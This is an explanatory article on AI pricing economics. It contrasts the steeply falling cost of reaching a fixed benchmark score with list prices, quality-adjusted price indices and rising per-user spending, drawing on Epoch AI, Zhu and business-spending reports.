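# Why AI spending per user can rise while the cost of a given level of AI performance falls

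## What do "price", "cost" and "spending" mean for AI?

Large language models are computer programs that read text and write text in reply. OpenAI offers its models to the public through ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic offers models called Claude. Customers usually pay either by the amount of text a model handles or through a monthly subscription.

People use the word "price" for several quantities that can move in opposite directions. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the cost of getting a model to reach a particular score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, was falling 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calls this cost the "price of thought". Two months earlier, *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026) described companies surprised by the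 size of their AI bills. We need to define some terms to tell whether the two reports conflict.

### Tokens and bills

Providers meter use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies between languages, and two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

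Input tokens are everything the model receives with a request, including the question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and descriptions of the tools the model may use. Output tokens are what the model writes. Providers price the two separately and charge more for output. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top public model, at $8 and $40, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for requests of up to 100,000 input tokens. For requests of that size, Fable's output tokens therefore cost 80 times as much as Haiku's.

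Users may never see much of the output they pay for. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, generating "reasoning tokens" as they do so. Users typically see a summary of this reasoning or nothing at all, but providers charge for all of it at the output rate. OpenAI says a single request can generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* shows a sample response with 348 output tokens, of which 312 were for reasoning and 36, or about 27 words, were for the answer. At the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for its mid-priced Claude Opus 5.5, the response would cost about 0.7 cents, nearly 90% of it for reasoning.

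Customers have some control over this through a setting called reasoning effort. A higher setting lets the model reason for longer. OpenAI tells its business customers that raising the effort does not change a model's price per token, but it can change how many tokens the model uses and therefore the customer's total bill.

Software usually reaches a model through an application programming interface, or API, and there the provider charges by the token. The calculation is a simple sum:

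charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed for an earlier request and can reuse. Providers sell it at a steep discount, which matters a lot in long sessions because each new request resends the earlier conversation. In Anthropic's example, an hour of programming with Claude Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents: 20 cents for 50,000 input tokens at $4 per million, 30 cents for 15,000 output tokens at $20 per million, and 8 cents for an hour of running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to about 43 cents.

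Subscribers on an ordinary monthly plan see none of this. They pay a flat fee, and the provider caps how much they can use, with higher caps on more expensive plans. Providers often sell the same model both ways. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, subscribers to several of the company's plans can use that model, and developers can buy it by the token. ChatGPT accounts don't always have a flat fee either, because OpenAI has agreements to charge some large organisations by the token.

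### Four quantities that people call the price of AI

The list price is the rate per million tokens that a provider publishes for a model. It is the first price a developer sees when choosing between models, and a small firm that pays by the token without a discount pays that rate. Combining the input and output prices into one number requires choosing how to weight them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses three parts input to one part output, which would give $16 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. The price also depends on the seller. Zhu found a model that had three prices at once when it was released: a launch discount from its developer, the standard price recorded by a comparison site, and the prices of resellers.

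Fixed-performance cost starts from a test score and asks for the cheapest way to reach it. At a given date, one takes every model on sale, at every setting, keeps those that reach the score, and picks the one that does so for the least money. In symbols:

fixed-performance cost = the minimum of (tokens per question × price per token), over all models and settings that reach the score

Epoch AI's "price of thought" is a quantity of this kind. The cheapest model that reaches a given score can change from month to month. If a new model reaches the same score for a tenth of the money, the fixed-performance cost falls by 90% on the day of release, even if no existing model gets cheaper. Buyers get the full saving only if their task stays the same, they need no better quality than before, and they switch models. A company that sorts incoming emails by subject might get the full saving, but it will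 go on paying its old model's price until it switches.

The average price paid is the total buyers spend across all their models, after all discounts, divided by the number of tokens they use. It can differ from the list price even for one customer using one model. In Anthropic's programming session, the token charges for 65,000 tokens are 50 cents without the cache ($7.69 per million) and 34.8 cents with it ($5.35 per million), at the same list prices. Anthropic also halves its token prices for batches of work that can wait, doubles them for faster answers on Fable, and may offer discounts to large customers.

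The choice of models moves the average further. A firm that bought half its output tokens from Fable and half from Haiku, at list prices, would pay an average of $20.25 per million output tokens, a price that no provider lists. Firms that use several models can calculate their own average, and a provider sees the same quantity as revenue per token. Zhu notes that enterprise pricing is largely proprietary and that discounts are not public, so outside researchers can track list prices much more closely than the prices people pay.

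Spending per user is the total bill for one person's AI use over a period, whether that person or an employer pays it. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, gave the example of spending $200 per month on each of 20,000 developers. That comes to $4 million a month, which is a large bill even if the price per token is low.

Cost figures for the same project can differ greatly depending on what they measure. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026), a particle-physics paper, describes the AI agents that helped with the calculation. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. At list prices, the agents' tokens would have cost about $18,000. Without the discount for cached tokens, which made up 97% of the agents'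 input, they would have cost closer to $100,000. The physicists paid neither amount because they used a subscription.

### How spending breaks down

Three factors make up the bill:

spending per user = tasks per user × tokens per task × average price per token

The units cancel to leave dollars per user. The equation is true by definition if the average price is total payments divided by total tokens, and those payments include small extras such as a fee for each web search. It doesn't by itself explain why spending changes, but it helps locate the cause, because if spending per user has risen, at least one of the three factors must have risen. Changes in the factors multiply, so a user who does twice as many tasks, with three times the tokens per task and at half the average price, spends three times as much.

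A fall in fixed-performance cost does not show how any of the three changed. It is a cost per question, so it does not depend on the number of tasks. It depends on tokens per task and price per token, but only through their product. A 13-fold fall could come entirely from a lower price per token, entirely from a model that needs fewer tokens, or from both. One of the two could even rise, as long as the other fell by more. OpenAI similarly warns customers comparing models that a lower price per million tokens does not necessarily mean a lower total, because models differ in how they split text and in how much they write.

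The larger gap is that fixed-performance cost describes the cheapest adequate model, and users are free to choose another. It is the least a user can pay, at current prices, for a task done to a given quality. When that minimum falls, users can pay less, stay with what they have, or spend the same amount or more on something better. Benchmark questions also only approximate the work people do with a model, so the minimum cost of a real task may fall faster or more slowly than that of a benchmark task.

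### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up, except for the 13-fold fall in cost. A user gives a model 100 tasks in a year, each using 20,000 tokens, and pays $10 per million tokens, for a total of $20. A year later, the same tasks at the same quality would cost about $1.54, 13 times less. Instead, the user switches to a newer model that has the same price per token as the old one but uses four times as many tokens per task. Because the answers are better, the user also gives it 50% more tasks.

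| | Tasks in the year | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20,000 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Second year, if the user repeats the old tasks at the old quality | 100 | 20,000 | $0.77 | $1.54 |
| Second year, what the user does | 150 | 80,000 | $10.00 | $120.00 |

The bill rose sixfold (4 × 1.5 × 1) in the same year that the old work became 13 times cheaper. In the middle row, the whole saving comes from a lower price per token, but 10,000 tokens per task at $1.54 per million would give the same $1.54.

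In the same market, a user who kept the old model and the old habits would pay $20 again, provided the model's price had not changed. A user who switched to the cheapest adequate model could do 1,300 of the old tasks for $20. The user in the table now pays 80 cents per task, up from 20 cents. Whether that is a good deal can't be judged from the bill alone, because it depends on what the better answers and the 50 extra tasks are worth.

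So the cost of a given level of AI performance can fall steeply while spending per user rises, even for the same people in the same year. Only evidence can show whether both are happening and, if so, what links them.

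## How fast is the cost of a fixed level of AI performance falling?

The 13-fold figure comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the Epoch AI report that Roodman and Bye summarised. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) credits the report to Emberson and Roodman. The researchers took five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on them at different times since 2023. They have published their data and code.

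### How the measure works

Epoch AI's main benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. For each target score, Epoch AI found the fixed-performance cost, which is the lowest cost per question among the models and settings (such as caps on how many tokens a model may write) that reach the score. The cost per question is the number of tokens used per question multiplied by the price per token. Repeating the search at later dates shows how the fixed-performance cost changes over time.

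This cost is the price of the cheapest model that reaches the given performance level, so a new model can lower it but can't raise it. It rises only if a provider raises a price or withdraws a model, and both are uncommon enough that some downward trend is almost guaranteed. Epoch AI's result is therefore informative because it shows how fast the cost falls.

Whether a model reaches a given performance level can depend heavily on its reasoning effort setting. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) gives scores for GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from nine evaluations. Luna scored 33.9 at low effort, 47.0 at high effort and 50.1 at extra-high effort. If the target were 45, Luna would reach it at high and extra-high effort but not at low effort. High effort would be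 the cheaper of the two passing settings, since more effort normally uses more tokens.

Choosing a model by price per token alone would often mean choosing the more expensive one. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models in pairs on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks, as it would if it had used nearly seven times as many tokens.

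Zou also found that the number of reasoning tokens could differ by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model answered the same question again, so a cost per question is informative only when averaged over many questions. Scores also vary by chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the score from a single run has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Some cheap models that should narrowly miss a threshold will pass it by luck, and taking the lowest cost among models that pass favours them. This becomes more likely as more cheap models go on sale, so the cost could appear to fall a little faster than it does. Running each model several times reduces the problem.

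Roodman and Bye's main example uses a threshold of 75% on GPQA Diamond, while TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) gives the threshold as 81.25%. The two figures may describe the same threshold. Each question has four options, so a model that knew 75% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 75% plus a quarter of the remaining 25%, which is 81.25%.

### The average, and how much it hides

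Roodman and Bye give separate rates for different kinds of benchmark, and for new and two-year-old levels of performance. The halving times in the last column follow from their quarterly rates.

| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | 3.3 months |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | 3.7–4.2 months |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8–3.0 months |
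| A level that a model has just reached | 66% | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

The yearly figures come from compounding the quarterly ones. A 47% fall leaves 53% of the cost, so four such quarters leave 0.53⁴, or 0.079, which is about one thirteenth of the original cost. This 13-fold fall is a reduction of 92%.

For most buyers, the last two rows of the table are more useful than the average. If the pattern holds, a company whose work needs only the performance of two years ago should expect its minimum cost to fall 4.7-fold, or 79%, in the next year. A budget that assumed a 13-fold fall would be too low by a factor of almost three. A company waiting for this month's best performance to become affordable can expect a faster fall.

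Roodman and Bye suggest that the slowdown comes from competition. The first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until rivals bring the price down. Another possible reason is that the first model to reach a level is often a large one built to do much more. Developers can then make big savings by releasing smaller models that only just reach the same level, but after that the easiest savings are gone.

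Costs don't fall smoothly either. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The cost of a given level of performance is the lowest cost among the models that reach it, so it falls only when somebody releases a cheaper qualifying model or cuts a price. If that cost stays flat for a year and then falls 13-fold in a week, its annual rate of decline is the same as if it had fallen 47% every quarter, but the customer pays far more over the year.

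The evidence is best for the three years since 2023. Roodman and Bye say the cost seems to have fallen at the same rate since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3, but they say the evidence from before 2023 is coarser. According to TechSpot, that earlier evidence relies on estimates and extrapolated trends.

Roodman and Bye also say the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. These multiples compare how long each technology took to achieve the same proportional fall in price. Battery costs fell about 100-fold in the 33 years from 1991 to 2024. At AI's rate of 13-fold a year, the same fall takes about 22 months, which is one-eighteenth of the time. The ranking is only approximate because the periods aren't well matched. The computing data end in 2001 and the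 electricity data in 1973.

### The 725-fold example

The report's best-known figure is for a single score, 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 could reach it in January 2025 for 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. They calculate a 725-fold fall (the rounded prices give 750). A thousand questions would have cost $300 with o3 and about 41 cents with Luna.

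This is much faster than the average trend. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold (13^1.5) in eighteen months, to 0.64 cents per question. Luna cost about one-fifteenth of that.

Some of the difference arises because costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. If the rate of decline slowed steadily from 66% per quarter at the start to 32% after two years, the cost would fall roughly 100- to 140-fold in the first 18 months, depending on the shape of the slowdown. That still leaves a factor of five or more unexplained. The choice of dates probably accounts for part of it, since the comparison ends on the release of an unusually cheap model, and a cost that falls in steps seems to fall fastest when the measurement ends just after a drop.

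There is also a problem with the first model's name. Roodman and Bye say OpenAI released o3 on January 31, 2025, but the model released that day was o3-mini, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) reported at the time and Artificial Analysis confirms. SiliconANGLE described o3-mini as a lower-cost version of o3, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model.

The date fits o3-mini, but the cost fits poorly. LLM Stats' *o3-mini* lists the model at $4.40 per million output tokens, so 30 cents would buy about 68,000 output tokens, a lot for one multiple-choice question. If the real threshold was 81.25%, it would also have been harder for o3-mini to reach. OpenAI said at launch that o3-mini at medium effort matched o1, an earlier model, on GPQA.

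The 30 cents seems more likely to be the cost for the full o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In that case, the 725-fold fall took about 15 months and was even faster than Roodman and Bye say. If the model was o3-mini and it used 10,000 output tokens per question (a figure assumed for illustration), the starting cost would have been 4.4 cents and the fall about 110-fold. The mix-up has little effect on the 47% average, which draws on five benchmarks over three years.

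### Other estimates

Before Epoch AI's report, in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2025). As evidence, he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is much faster than tenfold a year.

A month later, Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, published an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, for example, fell 40-fold a year. These were prices per token, so they didn't account for newer models writing more tokens per question. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls had all happened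 within the previous year and might not last.

The cost has also fallen quickly on programming tests. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, sees the result and tries again, with up to five attempts. GPT-4, a model from June 2023, cost about 60 cents per task. By mid-2025, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B could match its score for 0.14 cents per task, a fall of about 430-fold in two years. Across all scores from 5% to 55%, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, which is roughly a 65-fold drop per year.

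That WeirdML rate depends heavily on how the line is fitted. The halving time is 2.4 months (a 33-fold fall per year) if all the error is in the costs, and 1.7 months (146-fold) if all of it is in the dates. The calculation also applies the prices of summer 2025 to every model, including those released two years earlier. This makes little difference for models whose developers kept their prices unchanged, but some of the others may have cost more when they were new. The scores also aren't independent, because one cheap release can lower the cost of reaching many scores on the same day. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, gives an even shorter halving time of about 1.4 months, but it is based on only about a year of data.

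More recently, Benjamin Dichter of CatalystNeuro used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task and found that the cost of one level of performance fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to 2.2 cents in August. He also found that a given level cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before. Multi-step work by agents makes up 34% of the index he used, so a steep fall is not limited to exam questions.

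Two academic estimates of the rate are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and Zhu's quality-adjusted index of list prices falls by about half each year.

| Estimate | Period | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Three years to early 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| WeirdML | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Cost per task at a fixed score | About 65-fold (33 to 146) |
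| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to October 2025 | Benchmark cost, adjusted for quality | 5- to 10-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Cost per task at a fixed index level | About 30-fold |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Cost per question at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | 2025 to 2026 | List prices, adjusted for quality | About 2-fold |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure. Estimates that give a lot of weight to newly reached levels are high, which is consistent with Epoch AI's own 75-fold rate for those levels. Zhu's figure is low partly because he follows prices across the whole market, including models that are far from the cheapest for their quality. The estimates that track the cheapest route to a fixed score all show a fall of at least fivefold a year. A factor of 13 is a reasonable middle value, but a different set of benchmarks could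 easily have produced 8 or 25.

### Are investors paying for the fall?

Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that prices may be falling partly because investors subsidise users. AI companies have taken large sums from investors, and some sell at a loss. He expected the curve to look much flatter if it included those losses.

The objection works only if the subsidy keeps growing. We can write the price as

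price = provider's cost × k

where k is the price as a share of what the answer costs to produce. If k is always one half, customers pay half the true cost in every year, and the price falls exactly as fast as the cost does. A constant subsidy makes the whole curve lower without making it steeper. A falling k does make it steeper, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Suppose providers charged their full cost at the start and a smaller share of it at the end:

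| Share of cost that customers pay after three years | Fall due to the growing subsidy, in total | Fall in the underlying cost, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 13-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 6-fold |

So even if customers paid only a tenth of the cost, the subsidy would leave a sixfold annual fall unexplained. For subsidies to explain the whole trend, providers would have to charge less than a twentieth of a cent for each dollar they spend on answering. The same arithmetic applies to the premium that Roodman and Bye think companies charge for a new level of performance. When the premium disappears, k falls, and the price drops without any improvement in technology. A provider that went from charging twice its cost to charging half its cost would add a factor of four to the price decline over the whole period.

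Two complications support Lehr's argument. Fixed-performance cost follows the cheapest seller, so one company selling one model far below cost could set the figure for the entire market, even if its competitors covered their costs. A change in k also matters more over short periods. If k fell fourfold in a year when fixed-performance cost fell 13-fold, it would account for two of the 3.7 halvings, or more than half of the fall.

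However, company losses are hard to use as a correction, because a provider can profit on every answer and still lose money overall by spending heavily on its next model. Adding the whole loss to the price of today's answers would overstate what they cost to produce.

Open-weight models provide a better check because anyone can download them, so several hosting companies can sell the same model and compete on price. Llama 3.3 70B, which matched GPT-4 on WeirdML for 0.14 cents, is an open-weight model. If each task had still cost 60 cents to run, a host charging 0.14 cents would have had to cover 99.8% of the cost itself, so running a model at that level must have become far cheaper. The host's price doesn't cover what Meta spent on training the model, though, so Meta was still subsidizing users.

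Direct evidence also shows that hardware has improved. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as before. Investors don't have to fund this saving, but it is a small part of a 13-fold fall. The rest has to come from cheaper computing power, models that need less of it for the same answer, or lower margins. A growing subsidy may well contribute, but the evidence so far doesn't show how large it is.

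### Benchmark costs and market prices

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy for what AI actually costs in the market" and say their results are reasonably representative but not exact. TechSpot adds that the analysis "does not measure the average price of every AI product or task". News reports that present the 13-fold fall as a fall in what customers pay claim more than either statement supports.

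The proxy is good for some work. Dichter's team at CatalystNeuro wanted to know how often scientists reuse datasets from the DANDI Archive, a public collection of neuroscience data, so they had a model read about 10,000 papers and answer one question about each. In August 2026 the job cost a little over $100, or about a cent per paper, with a model whose performance would have been among the best that spring. At March prices it would have cost several thousand dollars. The job resembles a benchmark because it consists of many separate questions, the required quality stays the same, and the team can switch models whenever a cheaper one appears.

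Other work needs people as well as a model. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, software that checks the output and a person who approves it. Suppose a law firm pays $1 for a model to summarise a contract and $5 for an employee to check the summary. If the model becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls 15%, from $6.00 to $5.08. A better model that halved the checking time would save the firm more, even at the old price of $1.

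## Has the average price of AI fallen too?

Whether the average price has fallen depends on which average we use. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. Adjusted for improvements in the models, list prices fell by about 40% a year. American companies in one sample paid 41% less per token in September 2026 than in March. All of these changes are much smaller than a 13-fold fall each year.

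The list-price results come from *The Price of Intelligence*, which Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, revised in November 2026. He collected 21,024 monthly list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, many of them from archived web pages. His main comparisons use the 496 models whose quality he could estimate from benchmark scores.

### Two kinds of price index

A matched-model index tracks each model's price from month to month and averages the changes. Statistical agencies measure software prices this way. The method works well for a product that stays the same, such as a litre of milk, but it misses most of the changes in AI. If a provider releases a much better model at the price of its old one, the index shows no change, because the old model's price hasn't changed and the new model has no earlier price to compare with.

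A hedonic index compares prices at equal quality. Economists first estimate how much more a better product costs, then work out how the price of a given quality changes over time. They developed the method for goods such as computers, measuring quality by speed and memory. Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2023) applied it to clothes sold by Amazon, using product descriptions and photographs, in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*.

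To do this for AI, Zhu needed one number for each model's quality. No benchmark covers every model, so he combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks using the equation

log(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1, and θ is the model's capability. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale because a score of 60% on a hard benchmark gives a higher θ than 60% on an easy one. Ten of the benchmarks serve as anchors, which link older models to newer ones.

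He then fitted a regression to the list prices:

log(price) = α + β × θ + δ + error

The constant α sets the general level of prices. The gradient β is the extra (log) price of one more unit of capability. Each month's δ gives the price level that month for a model of fixed capability, so the changes in δ make up the hedonic index. If δ is 0.10 lower in June than in May, a model of the same capability has become about 10% cheaper.

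Zhu fitted the regression to 13 months at a time and kept only the change between the last two months. He then moved forward by a month, repeated the calculation and chained the changes together. This lets β vary, which matters because the premium for quality shrank. In the first 13 months, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.2 times as much, compared with about 1.6 times in the last 13 months.

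### Slightly dearer and much better

Zhu reports annual price changes in natural logarithms. A change of −x multiplies the price by e^−x, so only small changes are close to percentage changes.

| | Annual change in logs | Annual change in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | −0.07 | −7% |
| Hedonic index | −0.51 (95% interval −0.89 to −0.11) | −40% (−59% to −10%) |
| A 13-fold fall, for comparison | −2.56 | −92% |

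On these figures, the matched-model index misses 86% of the fall in quality-adjusted prices, though the interval is wide (37% to 97%).

The regression also allows an exact split of the hedonic index into two parts:

change in index = change in average log list price − β × change in average capability

The average list price rose by 0.07 a year, but the improvement in capability was worth 0.58 a year. The average price adjusted for capability therefore fell by 0.51 a year (0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51), entirely because models got better. On average, a model picked at random from those on sale in July 2026 would have cost slightly more per token than one picked in January 2025, but would have been 1.46 standard deviations more capable.

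The average list price rose while the matched-model index fell. Models that stayed on sale became a little cheaper, so the average must have risen because new models were more expensive, on average, than the models they joined or replaced.

The fall came in a few large steps, and half of it happened in two months, February and September 2025. Zhu attributes 34% of the February step to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 13% to o3-mini. In September, GPT-5 nano accounted for 43% and GPT-5 mini for 21%. Both are small, cheap OpenAI models. Existing models contributed almost nothing to either step. Because the rate depends on so few releases, it is sensitive to the choice of dates, and starting one month later, after the February step, lowers it from 0.51 to 0.43.

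From January to July 2026, the index rose by an estimated 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. This fits with what Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, saw among its customers. It had not yet seen broad price cuts when it published *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* in July.

The first version of Zhu's paper gave a faster rate of decline, 0.73 a year, or about half, because it included August 2026. Zhu took the August prices from live pages and all earlier prices from archived ones, and the two sources listed different sets of models. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Among the 203 models that he could find in both months, the median price change was zero, so the apparent August fall came from the change of source. Zhu dropped August after seeing the result, against a rule he had set beforehand,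 and he says so in the paper. Dropping it looks right, but that single month changed the annual rate by 0.22.

### How much the rate depends on the benchmarks

A capability score is an estimate, and the result depends on how Zhu handles the error in it. His planned method draws 20 plausible values of each model's capability and averages over them. This tends to make β too small, which makes the estimated fall too slow. He also tried two other methods. One treats the best estimate as exact. The other is a calibration that pulls uncertain scores towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. He doesn't know which method is correct for these data.

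The benchmarks may also be misleading. If a developer trains a model on text that includes a benchmark's questions, a problem called contamination, the model scores above its true capability. Zhu looked for benchmarks on which models from different years scored differently despite having the same estimated capability. He found this in six of the nine anchors he could test, then recalculated everything without those six.

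| Annual fall in logs | With all ten anchors | Without the six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (the planned method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimate treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The six central estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89, equivalent to quality-adjusted price falls of 29% to 59% a year. All are at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate. However, two of the three intervals calculated without the suspect anchor benchmarks include zero, so the evidence that quality-adjusted prices fell at all is weaker if those benchmarks are unreliable.

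Removing the six anchors hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998). But a price index also uses the distances between models, so a stable ranking doesn't show that contamination makes no difference. With all ten anchors, and the best estimates treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much. Without the six, it cost 1.6 times as much. The average gain in capability was about the same either way, so the estimated value of that gain roughly halved.

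One of the six is GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's main benchmark. If cheap new models had been trained on some of its questions, they would reach a fixed score too easily, and Epoch AI's estimate of the fall in cost would be too high. Zhu's test can't establish that this happened, because models released in different years differ in more than their exposure to a benchmark. The 13-fold average also includes four other benchmarks.

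### Why 40% and 13-fold can both be right

The same set of prices can show a large fall, a smaller fall or no change, depending on the measure. In a hypothetical market, five equally capable models each cost $10 per million tokens. A year later, four still cost $10, and a new model of the same quality has replaced the fifth at $0.77. The lowest price for that quality has fallen by a factor of 13. A matched-model index shows no change, because it compares only the four surviving models. A hedonic index, which averages the logs of all five prices, falls from $10 to $5.99, or by 40%.

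Zhu says his index differs from estimates like Epoch AI's mainly because they follow "one model at a time at the cheap edge of the market", while his covers every model on sale. His index also gives a model that nobody buys the same weight as a popular one.

Zhu's data suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. He also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. For models better than the January 2025 median, that price fell by 0.46 a year in logs, or 37%. For models better than three quarters of those on sale that month, it fell by 0.84 a year, or 57%, which is a 2.3-fold fall. The second figure is very uncertain (plausible values run from 0.22 to 1.45), but even the top of that range is only about a fourfold fall. Something else must explain the rest of the gap, and the possible reasons below are inferences that Zhu did not test.

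Part of the gap may come from the different units. Epoch AI's cost per question also falls when models need fewer tokens for the same score, and Zhu's main index doesn't capture that saving. The difference in units could also have the opposite effect if the cheap models use more tokens.

The choice of performance level probably matters more. Epoch AI found that prices fell much faster for newly reached levels than for older ones, and Zhu's thresholds were below the frontier even in January 2025. In his data, raising the threshold from the median to the top quarter nearly doubled the rate of price decline.

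The periods also differ, since Epoch AI's estimate starts in 2023 and Zhu's in 2025, but this seems less important. Even in the eleven months before Zhu's index stopped falling, its rate was only about 0.88 a year. The OECD, an intergovernmental research body, found almost the same rate for March 2023 to January 2025, according to Zhu, although its index also covers other kinds of AI models. Epoch AI's 725-fold example also falls almost entirely within Zhu's 18 months.

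The choice of models may explain a lot. Zhu had data on how much developers used 56 models in 2025 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The group's quality-adjusted price fell 7-fold a year if he counted every model equally and 22-fold if he weighted each by its share of tokens, so 13-fold lies between the two estimates. The sample is small, the intervals are wide, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most buyers. Still, the estimates show that a hedonic index doesn't always give a slow rate, and prices may have fallen faster for the models people use most.

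### The data on cost per completed task settle nothing

Buyers ultimately care about the cost of finished work, so Zhu also tried to estimate a quality-adjusted price per completed task. He multiplied each model's list price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then ran the same kind of regression.

| Version of the index | Months covered | Annual change in logs | 95% interval |
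|---|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| 7 months at a time | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13 months at a time | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The central estimates of the annual price change range from a 38% fall to more than a doubling, and every interval includes zero. These data are not enough to determine whether the cost of a completed task rose or fell.

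The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to earlier months. About two thirds of his observations therefore combine an old price with a later measurement of token use. If a provider changed a model in 2025 so that it produced half as many tokens, the index would not include the saving.

In the first version of the paper, Zhu concluded that the price per task had stopped falling, but has since withdrawn that conclusion. The data also can't be used as evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach some level of performance in Epoch AI's analysis.

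### What companies pay per token

Zhu's data covers only list prices. Buyers' actual prices fell faster than his index if discounts grew over the period, and more slowly if discounts shrank. He found no public record that would show which happened. He also left out consumer subscriptions and models sold inside other products, so his results don't show whether a ChatGPT or Claude plan has become better value.

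The average price that American businesses pay for OpenAI and Anthropic tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to Ramp's records of what some companies pay (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). This "effective price" is not adjusted for quality.

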